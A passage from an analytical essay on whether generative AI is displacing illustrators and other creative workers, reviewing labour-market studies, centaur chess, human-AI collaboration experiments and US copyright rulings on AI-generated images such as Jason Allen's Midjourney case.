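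Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* (2024) objects that such declines began before the tools were released. Growth in the jobs that software could most easily automate peaked in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and growth in image jobs peaked about half a year before image generators arrived. An earlier decline doesn't undermine a difference-in-differences estimate if image and manual jobs were declining at the same rate. But if image jobs were already falling by 2% a month and manual jobs by 1%, a gap of about 8% would open within eight months even if AI had no effect.

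The end of the pandemic boom in online work is a likely cause of the early decline. Rising interest rates are another, since small firms that pay more to borrow may cut design before repairs or deliveries. To rule these out, researchers would need to follow the same clients over time and see whether those who bought an AI subscription stopped hiring freelancers sooner than similar clients who didn't. Both freelance studies also cover the first months of these tools, when image generators still had obvious faults.

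### Earnings and hours across the arts

Official statistics cover many more artists than any one website. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025), a working paper that the *Journal of Cultural Economics* published in 2026, compares artistic occupations that AI could affect strongly with those it could affect less, from 2017 to 2024. The data on wages and salaried jobs come from a government survey of employers, and the data on individuals, including the self-employed, come from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

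In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis ranks occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could do or help with. The scores include about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, around 0.50 for art directors, 0.27 for craft artists, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers.

Earnings did not clearly fall in occupations more exposed to AI. The estimated effects on earnings are close to zero and in some versions slightly positive, though W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Makridis as saying that the standard errors were high. The effect on employment is less clear, but growth was weaker in 2023 in some highly exposed occupations. The clearest change was in hours worked, which rose among exposed artists from 2022 and stayed higher through 2024.

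When artists work longer hours for flat earnings, their hourly pay falls. If an artist's hours rise by 5% and her annual income by 1%, she earns nearly 4% less per hour. Makridis thinks AI may explain the longer hours. But ChatGPT can have had little to do with a rise that began in 2022, because it came out at the end of that November. Image generators came out a few months earlier. Some of the extra hours probably have another cause, perhaps the recovery from the pandemic.

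The exposure scores are a bigger problem for studying illustration, because they measure what language models can do, not image generators. Suppose the index rated illustrators as barely exposed. Image generators might cut their earnings by 10% while dancers in the same low-exposure group lost nothing, for an average loss of 5%. If language models cut earnings in the high-exposure group by 2%, exposed artists would look 3 points better off, even though AI had hurt both groups. An index of the tasks that image generators can do would reduce this problem.

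Hollywood strikes also complicate the 2023 results. Film and television actors, who have low exposure scores, were on strike from July to November. Their lost earnings would make more exposed occupations look better by comparison, which could help explain why those occupations had a small advantage in 2023 that partly faded in 2024. But directors and animators also lost work when productions stopped, so the net effect is uncertain. Repeating the analysis without film and television workers would be a simple check.

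Like the surveys of working artists, both datasets stop tracking people who leave the profession. The results also end in 2024, and Makridis says they describe the early days of generative AI.

### More than 200,000 lost jobs

The economics writer Joseph Politano calculates in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. These industries had lost jobs this quickly for this long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Film, television and sound recording lost more than 100,000 jobs, almost a third of that sector's total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000.

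Those two sectors account for all but about 30,000 of the 200,000 lost jobs. The rest came from other sectors, including broadcasting, streaming and graphic design. The count therefore mainly reflects losses among film crews and newspaper and magazine staff. It also covers only jobs on company payrolls, so it excludes most freelance illustrators.

Politano doesn't claim to know how many of these jobs were lost to AI. He calls proof extremely difficult, partly because media companies keep quiet about their use of AI, both to avoid angering the public and to protect their copyrights. His best evidence is that every digital branch of the arts is shrinking while in-person entertainment is growing. Wilkins (2026) reports the same figures under a less careful headline, *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*.

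Comparing digital with in-person work doesn't isolate AI's effect. Theatres and concert halls closed during the pandemic and were still rehiring afterwards, so they would have grown faster than film studios even without AI. Axios (2026) lists other reasons for the decline in film and music, including the end of the boom in streaming programmes, company mergers and productions moving abroad. Interest rates also rose from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% in 2023, which made it more expensive to finance films and other projects that earn money only when finished. These changes happened while AI was spreading, so timing alone can't separate their effects from AI's.

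### Why Otis College blames something else

*Creative Disruption* (April 2026), a report from Otis College of Art and Design by the economic researchers Patrick Adler and Taner Osman, found that California's creative economy fell from 848,000 jobs in late 2022 to about 734,000 in 2025. Film, television and sound lost 29.6% of their jobs and traditional media lost 33.8%. Otis states that AI is not responsible for the losses.

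Adler and Osman used three measures of exposure to AI and found that the most exposed quarter of creative occupations had grown faster than the rest of the economy. Writers, artists and software developers had gained jobs since ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers had lost them.

This result is hard to apply to artists because it includes software developers. Otis counts new media as part of the creative economy, and that sector makes up a quarter of the state's creative jobs. A large and growing group of programmers could hide a fall among illustrators or copywriters. None of the exposure measures specifically covers what image generators can do, a limitation they share with Makridis's, and one dates from 2021, before these tools were in wide use. Separate figures for illustrators and graphic designers would be more informative than an average for the whole exposed quarter.

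The second argument uses a shift-share analysis, which divides a change in a state's jobs into three parts. Let E be the number of jobs at the start, g the growth of the whole national economy, n the growth of the industry nationally and s its growth in the state:

change in jobs = E × g + E × (n − g) + E × (s − n)

Suppose a state has 100,000 film jobs. The national economy grows by 4%, while film jobs fall by 10% nationally and by 20% in the state. The state's net loss of 20,000 jobs then has three parts, which are a gain of 4,000 from national growth, a loss of 14,000 because the film industry did worse than the economy as a whole, and a loss of 10,000 specific to the state.

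Otis attributes half of California's 114,000 lost jobs to how the creative industries performed nationally and the other half, 57,000, to conditions in the state. It then tests whether AI explains the Californian half, reasoning that firms facing high costs would replace workers with AI sooner. It finds no sign that AI does, because the sectors most exposed to AI did at least as well in California as elsewhere.

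That test can't rule out AI as a cause of the other half. If AI had cut film jobs equally in every state, the whole loss would be counted under the industry's national performance, just as losses from a decline in streaming would be. The analysis shows where jobs were lost, but identifying the cause requires other evidence.

Otis has some evidence for causes other than AI. Streaming companies spent more on programmes than subscriptions covered, then cut their budgets, and many of the expensive programmes were made in California. Prices there are about 11% above the national average and housing costs are more than 50% higher, so employers have to pay more. Advertisers had been moving away from television and print for years before ChatGPT. These are persuasive explanations of why jobs fell, but Otis doesn't estimate how many were lost to each cause, so some losses could still be due to AI.

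Outside California, New York has also lost film jobs, a quarter of its total, according to Gioino (2026) in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*. The urbanist Richard Florida, whom Otis thanks for supporting its report, says AI both enhances and eliminates work and expects it to threaten what he calls "grind-out jobs".

According to the Otis report, about 46% of American publishing firms and 43% of film and sound firms used AI in some part of their business, compared with 20% of all firms and about the same share in the performing arts. Politano also counts the most lost jobs in publishing and film. This overlap doesn't prove a link between AI and job losses, and several studios told Otis that they used AI mainly for email, billing and dealing with suppliers. But it makes a link harder to rule out.

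Comparing different jobs on the same productions could separate the effect of AI from that of the streaming slump. When a studio makes fewer programmes, concept artists, storyboard artists, carpenters and drivers should all lose work. AI can do part of the artists' work but little of the carpenters' or drivers'. If concept artists' hours per production fell while carpenters' held steady, the slump could not explain the difference. Payroll records divided by job and production would allow this test, and studios already need them to pay their crews.

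### What the interviews add

Otis also interviewed more than 20 creative workers in film, animation and software. None described AI as having replaced an entire role, and Otis concluded from this that AI replaces tasks, not workers. But one video editor said there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor, only suggestions about tools to use instead. Counts of layoffs don't include assistants who were never hired. According to Otis, budgets once meant for junior staff are moving to software, which threatens the training that beginners get from working beside experienced people. The Muddy Colors blog feared the same loss for illustrators.

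Supervising the software can also take more work than it saves. The owner of a visual effects company described a prominent television production where 15 artists fixed AI output, at a cost that cancelled the savings. Those artists had work because the AI performed badly, and employment figures would not show that they had become reverse centaurs.

Other interviewees hid their use of AI. One editor feared that admitting it would make them look expendable. Employers can't act on time savings they don't know about, so some job losses may come only after managers find out. People who conceal AI use at work may also conceal it in official surveys, which would make comparisons between users and non-users less accurate.

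### Adobe's job advertisements

Adobe's June 2026 report, *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work*, describes "redistribution rather than replacement". American job advertisements for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300, and the share asking for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%. Adobe sells AI tools, so it has a commercial reason to reach a hopeful conclusion.

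The two counts come from different sources. For the first, Adobe used about 28,000 advertisements mentioning creative software from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its rules, so Adobe based the second on about 25,000 advertisements from a data company, Revelio Labs. Creative professionals made up about 38% of the first set and 45% of the second. If Revelio covers or classifies creative roles differently, the number could rise by 8% without any increase in demand. Adobe discloses the change and notes that advertisements don't measure hires.

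Even with a consistent source, seven months would be too short to show a trend. Employers may advertise more in April than in September, and the comparison starts about three years after image generators became popular, so it doesn't include jobs lost before then. Most freelance commissions never become job advertisements. Several years of advertisements from one source, linked to payroll records, would show whether employers filled the posts and what they paid.

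However, Adobe also found that some of the creative workers it surveyed were making fewer social media posts because clients now generated their own. It found that about 12 million Americans are training to move into creative work, roughly three times the number of current professionals and creative students combined. If one in 20 of them succeeded, the combined group would grow by about 15%. The added competition could lower pay even as the number of advertisements rose.

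*AI and the creative industries* (Davies, Siddique and colleagues, 2025), a report from the London School of Economics' Growth Lab, has a similar conflict of interest. It was written with funding from Netflix, which buys large quantities of the visual effects work it discusses. Davies and colleagues see AI as mostly helping workers, and cite a forecast that the global visual effects industry will grow from $10.8 billion in 2023 to $25 billion in 2030. Revenue could grow that much even with fewer artists employed, if the extra money goes to software companies and studio owners. They also rely on an Adobe figure that 83% of professionals use generative AI, so the two reports aren't fully independent.

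### Records that could separate AI from other causes

In *AI, Output, and Employment* (2026), Johnston and Makridis used administrative records covering almost every US employer to compare industries and states that differ in their exposure to AI. They checked the results with controls for each industry in each year, which remove any shock that hits a whole industry at once, such as the streaming slump or a national rise in interest rates.

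Johnston and Makridis found that one standard deviation more exposure to AI was associated with 7% more output. Employment rose by 4% where AI probably needs a person to work with it, and did not change significantly where AI could do the task alone. This resembles the difference between a centaur and a tool that replaces the worker. They also conclude that AI has reduced labour's share of income, so workers can keep their jobs and still receive a smaller share of what they help to produce.

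These results cover the whole economy, not artists specifically. The effects began in 2021, before the image generators that illustrators worry about, so they partly reflect older kinds of AI. Employers' records also leave out self-employed people.

Tax returns would be more useful for studying self-employed illustrators, because they include freelance income and allow researchers to follow the same people for years, even if they leave the profession. If researchers could match the tax records of illustrators and comic artists to their Pixiv posts, they could repeat the comparison by Kim and colleagues using income instead of uploads. They could also see whether the artists who stopped posting in late 2022 had found other paid work.

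## Whether a human with AI beats AI alone, and for how long

Whether illustrators' work lasts depends partly on whether an artist using AI can give a client something that the AI can't produce alone. Even complete tax records couldn't settle this, because they show only past incomes. Supporters of human-AI collaboration often point to chess, where two amateurs with ordinary computers won the 2005 freestyle tournament. Chess since then offers two decades of evidence on how long the human advantage lasts.

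### What became of centaur chess

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared 850 performances by freestyle teams between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by programs playing without human help. He checked the moves with Stockfish 4, a program from 2013. His measures included how often players chose the move Stockfish rated best and their average error, meaning how much worse their moves were than the best-rated ones.

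The human advantage was already small enough to depend on the measure. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 best scores for matching Stockfish's choices, compared with about 50 expected in an even contest, but their average error was slightly larger than the programs'. For example, a team that finds the best move eight times out of ten and loses half a pawn on each of the other two has an average error of 0.10 pawns, while a program that finds the best move six times and loses 0.2 pawns on each of the other four has an average error of only 0.08. The programs with the smallest errors had more time to think than the teams, so the comparison may understate what the teams could do.

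Correspondence chess has a longer record. Its players have days to think about each move and may use any program, so each game is between two human-computer pairs. In the world championship final that the Croatian engineer Leonardo Ljubicic won, 87% of the games were draws. The Washington Times (2016) quoted his view that success came from having the patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent". *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a post on Chess.com, reports 119 draws in the 136 games of the final that ended in 2022. One player lost 13 of the other 17 games, and 4 of the 120 games he did not play in had a winner.

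The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws. The other ten games counted as wins only because a former champion died during the event (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, International Correspondence Chess Federation). Ten people now share the title. According to Tani's report for 2026, 54% of the games in the following final had finished, all as draws.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 2022 final, describes a game from a few years earlier in which he improved on the programs' choice. They rated castling highest because it left White a pawn ahead, although the resulting endgame was a certain draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the programs to calculate. Within about two years, engines built on neural networks had removed most such chances. In his championship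 game against Sergey Osipov, he had to abandon a slow plan because it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, after which the rules allow a draw. One of his two wins in that final came from a clerical error. He expects artists, among others, to face similar stress in their professions within a decade.

Draws show that almost nobody's contribution is now large enough to win. Draws alone don't prove that the people contribute nothing, since two pairs with equally good human partners would also tend to draw.

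Observers disagree about when humans stopped contributing. In December 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself chess and beaten Stockfish, Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* concluded that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to a team. But the match didn't test this, because Stockfish played without a human partner. The writer Gwern, whom the forum user avturchin quotes in *Gwern about centaurs*, thought the era had lasted "barely a decade". Edwards's account implies that people with days to think could still help until about 2021.

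Many human players contributed by choosing between programs that disagreed, as Cramton and Stephen did in 2005. Software can now do this too. A DeepMind system, described in *Diversifying AI* (2023) and Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero with different strategies. When one approach gets stuck, the system turns to another. It did better than AlphaZero alone, both in play and on puzzles by the physicist Roger Penrose that ordinary chess programs misjudge.

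### How pairs compare with their stronger member

Researchers have made the same kind of comparison in many other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

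Human-AI pairs beat both people alone and AI alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people working alone identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while those who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. This would explain why a centaur can beat the AI for some years and then do worse than it as the software improves, even if the person gets no worse.

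On tasks that involved making something, such as a text or an image, human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.19), but the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, which is consistent with anything from a small loss to a moderate gain. The estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* says that about 10% of the papers covered content creation, or about seven of the 74. The experiments also predate today's image generators. The evidence is clearer that pairs did better on creative tasks than on decisions, where they did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). Chance is unlikely to explain that difference (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues think it arises because making a picture takes both inspiration, where people may be stronger, and routine filling in of detail, where AI does at least as well.

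Comparing a human-AI pair with whichever partner did better alone also makes the pair look slightly worse than it is. Suppose the person, the AI and the pair are all equally good, and researchers estimate each one's average with a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, roughly what 50 participants would give. The higher of the two solo averages will, on average, be about 0.08 standard deviations too high by chance, so the pair will seem to lose by that much. This bias can't explain all of the overall loss of 0.23, but it is largest when the person and the AI are about equally good, as they may be in creative work.

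Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) repeated the exercise in October for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. In 420 papers, pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone (171 effect sizes), pairs did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). People and AI performed about equally well on creative tasks, but AI was clearly ahead on decisions. Pairs came closer to synergy when each partner had its own part of the job, as with the Chinese hobbyist who draws the sketch and lets AI add the base colours. This is only a correlation across different experiments. The newest models are also probably scarce in the data, because studies often take a year or more to reach a journal.

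### Artists against a model using the same generator

Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, tested whether training in art helps people to use an image generator. They recruited 50 professional artists, with an average of 22 years' experience, and 49 laypeople with similar education and first languages. Everyone used Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a fast, open generator. In one task, participants wrote a prompt of up to 30 words to copy a picture as closely as possible. In the other, they tried to make a picture as different as possible from the one they saw, using a prompt whose first words were fixed. They had two minutes for each prompt, then chose one of four results.

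A program measured each result's cosine similarity to the original. The artists' copies were closer than laypeople's by 0.03, and their creative pictures were further away by 0.02. These differences are small, but they remained after the researchers controlled for experience with AI tools. The artists were no better than laypeople at picking the most suitable of the four results. The four usually looked very similar, and the best-of-n model predicts that good taste adds least when the options are alike.

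Eisenmann and colleagues then gave the same tasks to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, which looked at the original and wrote prompts for the same generator. It copied about as well as the artists. Its creative pictures were on average 0.05 further from the original than the artists' pictures, more than twice the gap between artists and laypeople. So artists using the generator did no better on average than a language model using it.

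The most successful pictures in both tasks were still by people. Part of that lead may come from the artists making more creative attempts, about 200 between them to GPT-4o's 40. If all the attempts came from the same bell curve, the best of 200 would be about 2.75 standard deviations above average and the best of 40 about 2.16. The artists' pictures were also more varied than the model's, which would help them produce the most extreme results.

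Pictures in the creative task were scored only on how much they differed from the original, so an incoherent picture could score well. Nobody could revise a prompt after seeing the result, so the experiment compared two sources of one-shot prompts and provides little evidence about a feedback loop that lasts an afternoon.

In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2026) had people judge pictures made by humans and by AI. They showed abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people, and each participant imagined pictures based on a shape and drew one of them. The researchers then had Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 generator they had tuned to imitate the participants' drawing style, make pictures from the same shapes. Some prompts included an idea from one of the human participants, while others gave only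 a basic instruction.

The 255 raters, who didn't know who had made each picture, scored the artists highest on a combined measure of creativity. Non-artists scored 0.35 points below the artists, AI with a human idea 0.43 below (not reliably different from the non-artists), and unguided AI 0.83 below. A single human idea therefore closed nearly half the gap between the generator and the artists. But the artists, using pencil and paper, outscored the generator even when it had a person's idea, so this is no evidence of synergy for them.

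In its announcement *Human creativity still surpasses “creative” generative AI, according to recent research*, the Computer Vision Center, one of the institutes involved, calls AI creativity in image generation a myth. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from one 2023 generator, Stable Diffusion XL. It turns a description into a picture but isn't built to think of a subject first, which is what the human idea supplied. In the experiment by Eisenmann and colleagues, GPT-4o supplied the ideas instead and did at least as well as the artists. Rondini and colleagues left out newer models that combine language and images because those models could not be controlled in the same way.

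### What newer models can do alone

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DesignTaste*, tested six recent commercial image generators against award-winning designs. They wrote 403 short briefs based on the winners, covering posters, packaging, books, illustration and other work. Each generator made one picture per brief without access to the original. An AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, then scored every picture, including the winners, with their sources hidden.

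Five of the six generators scored slightly lower overall than the award winners. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst scored 75.8 out of 100 on posters, against 78.3 for the winners, and 79.7 on the other designs, against 80.3. All six trailed the winners on originality, by 4 to 16 points. On posters, all six beat the winners on visual organisation, which covers how a composition guides the viewer's attention. The sixth generator, ArtArk, scored higher than the winners overall, but the benchmark's code is stored in an online account named after ArtArk, so that result needs independent confirmation.

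These scores are reliable only if the AI judge rates pictures as people would. In Rondini and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored AI pictures much higher than people did. If the newer judge has the same bias, the scores understate the award winners' lead over the generators. But the winners' work is much better than most commissioned work, so an ordinary illustrator has a smaller lead. The generators also had only one attempt each, with no chance to revise. Some of the winning designers may have used AI, since the awards date from 2025 and 2026.

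A second AI can take over the artist's side of the feedback loop. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one GPT-4 program proposed a short solution to a problem, such as saving water, and another criticised it and scored it out of 10. The first revised its solution until it received a 10, which took about four exchanges. Trained human judges found the results more creative than those of 102 pairs of people and, on two of the three problems, more creative than those of a single AI that answered once. Luan and colleagues attribute the gain to repeated criticism and revision, which also helped human-AI pairs in Luan's earlier experiments.

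Most people in the human pairs were not professionals, and each received £7 for a 40-minute session. The experiment also had no group of people working with AI, so it doesn't show whether a person would have improved on the two programs. But it does show that a loop of proposal and criticism can produce a gain without human involvement.

### How the artist's contribution could shrink

In the best-of-n model, the artist's value lies in recognising the best variant. Suppose her judgement has a correlation a with the client's, an AI judge's has a correlation m, and their mistakes are independent. The greatest accuracy the two can reach together, R, is given by:

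R² = (a² + m² − 2a²m²) ÷ (1 − a²m²)

The table takes an artist with a = 0.6 and lets the AI judge improve.

| AI judge alone | Simple average of artist and AI | Best possible weighting | What the artist adds at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

With 16 variants to choose from, the most she can add to the quality of the chosen picture falls from 0.59 standard deviations to 0.23, and then to 0.02, even though her judgment is as good as before. In the last row, giving her opinion the same weight as the AI's makes the choice worse than if the AI chose alone, as happened with the hotel reviews.

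Rondini and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how well AI could judge pictures as of GPT-4o. The correlation between its ratings and people's was between 0.13 and 0.44, depending on the criterion, and was weakest for originality. After it saw some drawings with people's ratings of them, the correlations rose to between 0.57 and 0.68, which moved it from around the first row of the table to around the second. How well an individual illustrator would predict the same ratings is unknown, so the artist's 0.6 is only an assumption.

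The model also assumes that the client's taste decides which picture is best. An artist working for herself, unlike a chess player, sets her own standard, so a = 1 and an AI judge can't improve on her choice. The same is partly true when a client hires an artist for her point of view, as The New Yorker did with Szauder.

### What audiences pay for

Prospect's *Escaping checkmate* describes how human chess survived even though a phone app can outclass top grandmasters. People still want to watch other people play, under rules that forbid computer help. The freestyle tournaments, by contrast, ended in 2008. Correspondence chess continues, partly as a hobby. Tani reports that entries to the preliminary rounds of its world championship rose by 23% in 2026, but that the latest final began with 15 players because the federation could not find the usual 17 willing players. If art followed this pattern,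 work by people alone would keep its audience and many hobbyists would still enjoy the tools, but few clients would pay for work by a human-AI team.

Most experiments on AI art hide who made each picture, so they leave out any value that people place on a human maker. Yet that value affects what an illustrator can charge. In the earlier example, a publisher could spend $20 to generate a cover worth $500 to it or hire an illustrator whose cover was worth $800. If h is the extra amount that a human-made cover is worth to the publisher because its readers care who made it, then:

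highest fee = cost of generating + difference in quality + h

The publisher would pay up to $320 if h is zero and $470 if h is $150. If the generator becomes as good as the illustrator, those figures fall to $20 and $170. After that, better software can't reduce the fee much further, and the remaining fee depends almost entirely on h.

Sales records give some indication of how large h is. On Goldberg and Lam's image marketplace, buyers accepted labelled AI images in place of some others, so at least some customers for stock pictures put little value on a human maker. The buyers in Fang, Qian and Mou's study of digital paintings paid mainly for the artist's reputation, so they may care less about whether software was used than about who the artist is, which helps established artists more than beginners. Neither study compared prices for the same picture with and without a label, so neither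 can measure h. A seller could measure it by offering similar prints from one artist, telling buyers truthfully which ones involved AI, and varying the prices to see how much more people will pay for those made without it.

The extra value h may not extend to artists who use AI for part of the work. Conventions that ban AI art generally don't make exceptions for a hand-drawn sketch with generated colours, and art directors who blacklist AI users don't ask how much they used it. Such buyers attach h only to work by artists who refuse the tools. A centaur would have to earn the whole fee through quality, and the software is catching up on quality.

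### What would show that the human share is falling

Researchers can measure the artist's contribution as the difference in quality between what she makes with AI and what the AI makes alone from the same brief. For a fair test, the AI working alone needs a second program to criticise and choose among its pictures, with as many rounds of revision as the artist has. People who commission illustrations would compare the results twice, first without knowing who made them and then knowing. Researchers would repeat the test with each new generation of models. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) already has creative professionals compare the work of 13 models at ideation, mockup and refinement, and work by artists with and without AI could be added.

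If the artist's lead in the blind comparison shrank from one generation to the next, her judgement would be adding less. If the lead became negative, her changes would be making the pictures worse on average by the clients' standards. A lead that appeared only when clients knew who had made each picture would reflect the value they place on human origin. The change would probably show first in originality, because it is the quality on which all six generators in *DesignTaste* were behind.

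The market could give a similar signal if clients who now pay artists to direct a generator began using the generator without them, while fees for handmade work held steady. Buyers would then still be paying for art made by hand, but no longer for an artist to direct the AI.

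## Who controls the tools: contracts, credit and copyright

An illustrator can be good at directing an image generator and still have little say over how she uses it. The Chinese illustrator who made many more drawings for her company for about the same pay would have earned more if she had charged by the drawing, at least until rivals with the same software cut their prices.

Who benefits from AI tools depends on whether artists can refuse to use them, spend longer on a picture or reject the output without losing the job. Contracts settle most of this, so they largely determine whether an artist is what Doctorow calls a centaur or a reverse centaur. Copyright law also matters because it determines whether a client can own a picture that a machine made.

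### Does repeated prompting make someone an author?

Copyright lets the author of a work control who may copy and sell it. It covers expression, meaning the particular form a work takes, but not ideas. An illustrator who draws a fox in a raincoat owns the copyright in her drawing, but anyone else may draw their own fox in a raincoat. In the United States the author must be human, so someone who uses an AI generator has to show that the expression came from them.

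The US Copyright Office published a report on AI-generated work on 29 January 2025. Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), says that copyright can protect such work only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements. The Office found that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025).

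The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes one of the Office's examples, a generated picture of a cat in a robe. The prompt had settled some features of the picture, but not the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or expression, nor the human hand that appeared for no reason. The Office also rejected the argument that repeated prompting changes this, comparing it to rolling dice again, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. The best-of-n model also assumes that the artist controls none of the individual draws, even though the best picture in a batch improves as the batch grows.

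An artist who contributes more than prompts can own what she contributed. If she starts from her own sketch and the sketch is still visible in the result, her copyright covers that part. It can also cover her changes to a generated picture, or a creative arrangement of several. In 2023 the Copyright Office followed this approach with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic that Kris Kashtanova made with Midjourney, protecting the text and the arrangement but not the individual pictures. Kawa would likewise probably own his retouching and his page sequence, but not all of the underlying material. A work doesn't lose protection merely because the artist used AI as an aid, according to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*.

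### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen is challenging the rule in court over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a Midjourney image that won first place at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how he made it. He says he entered prompts "at least 624 times". Midjourney returned four pictures each time, so he saw about 2,500. He chose one, had Midjourney make variations and chose again. He then enlarged the picture, repaired flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again.

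Allen applied to register the work that September without mentioning AI. The Office learned about Midjourney from news coverage and asked for his prompts. He declined to supply them but described what they covered, including subject, tone, colour, composition and style. An examiner offered to register the changes he had made himself if he gave up any claim to the generated image. Allen refused, lost two requests for reconsideration and sued in September 2024.

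The Office compares prompting to commissioning. It cites a 1989 case in which a court denied authorship to a woman who had told programmers what her company needed but had done none of the coding. In 1990, a court ruled the same way on a house builder who had given a contractor a thumbnail sketch and approved the final plans. A person can be an author without doing the physical work, but only if whoever carries it out adds nothing of substance. A man who assembled a set of maps met that test in a 1991 case because he had directed the printer in specific detail.

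Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the 1884 case in which the Supreme Court recognised a photographer as the author of a portrait. Napoleon Sarony had posed Oscar Wilde, chosen his costume and arranged the light, so he determined much of what the camera recorded. In the Office's view, Midjourney's training data and random starting noise determined most of what appears in Allen's picture.

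But many photographers don't arrange their subjects. A wildlife photographer who takes 600 photos and keeps one owns the copyright because she chose where to stand, how to frame the bird and when to press the button. Allen can argue that his instructions on composition and colour contributed as much. He weakened that argument by keeping his prompts secret, because nobody can compare them with the picture.

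The Office treated the hundreds of attempts as a sign that prompts don't work as direct instructions. Making many revisions doesn't always mean lacking control, since Schön's student Petra also redrew her school after noticing effects she hadn't planned. But Petra drew each version herself, whereas Allen mostly chose among pictures that the software had made. If the Office is right, the law gives little credit to the contribution that supporters of the centaur approach value most, because an artist can use good judgment to pick the best of 2,500 pictures and still have no ownership of it. In his motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), Allen stresses that the picture won a competition, but a prize is evidence of its quality and doesn't show that he was its author.

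Allen asked the court in August 2025 to decide the case without a trial, and the Office did the same in January 2026. The Artificial Inventor Project, a group that campaigns for legal protection of AI-generated work, lists his last reply on 27 February. The case was still pending in Colorado on 28 May, when the law firm Faegre Drinker published *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The judge must defer to the Office on questions of fact but interpret the statute independently, so the outcome depends largely on whether he treats authorship as a question of fact or of law.

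On 2 March the Supreme Court declined to hear a related case brought by Stephen Thaler, but that doesn't settle Allen's, because Thaler had named his software as the author and Allen names himself. Britain changed its law in 1988 so that the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements for creating it. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man's copyright in a Stable Diffusion image because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings.

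### Why ownership affects pay

A publisher that can't own a picture can't stop competitors from copying it. This gives an illustrator something to sell besides quality. The earlier formula for the highest fee a publisher would pay needs one more term, o, the value to the client of owning the picture:

highest fee = cost of generating + difference in quality + h + o

With the earlier figures, and no extra value placed on a human maker (h = 0), the publisher would pay the illustrator up to $320. If owning the cover is worth another $200 to the publisher, that limit rises to $520. If the generator then becomes as good as the illustrator, the limit falls to $220, compared with $20 if ownership had no value.

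The value of o varies greatly between jobs. It is high for a mascot or game character that a company wants to put on toys, and low for a picture that illustrates one magazine article. It is close to zero for mood boards and early concept sketches, which clients never publish, so copyright gives concept artists little protection. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a case where o is high. Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon that looks like a stick, came from seven prompts and became one of the best-known characters in a genre of absurd online memes. The parties now dispute who, if anyone, owns it.

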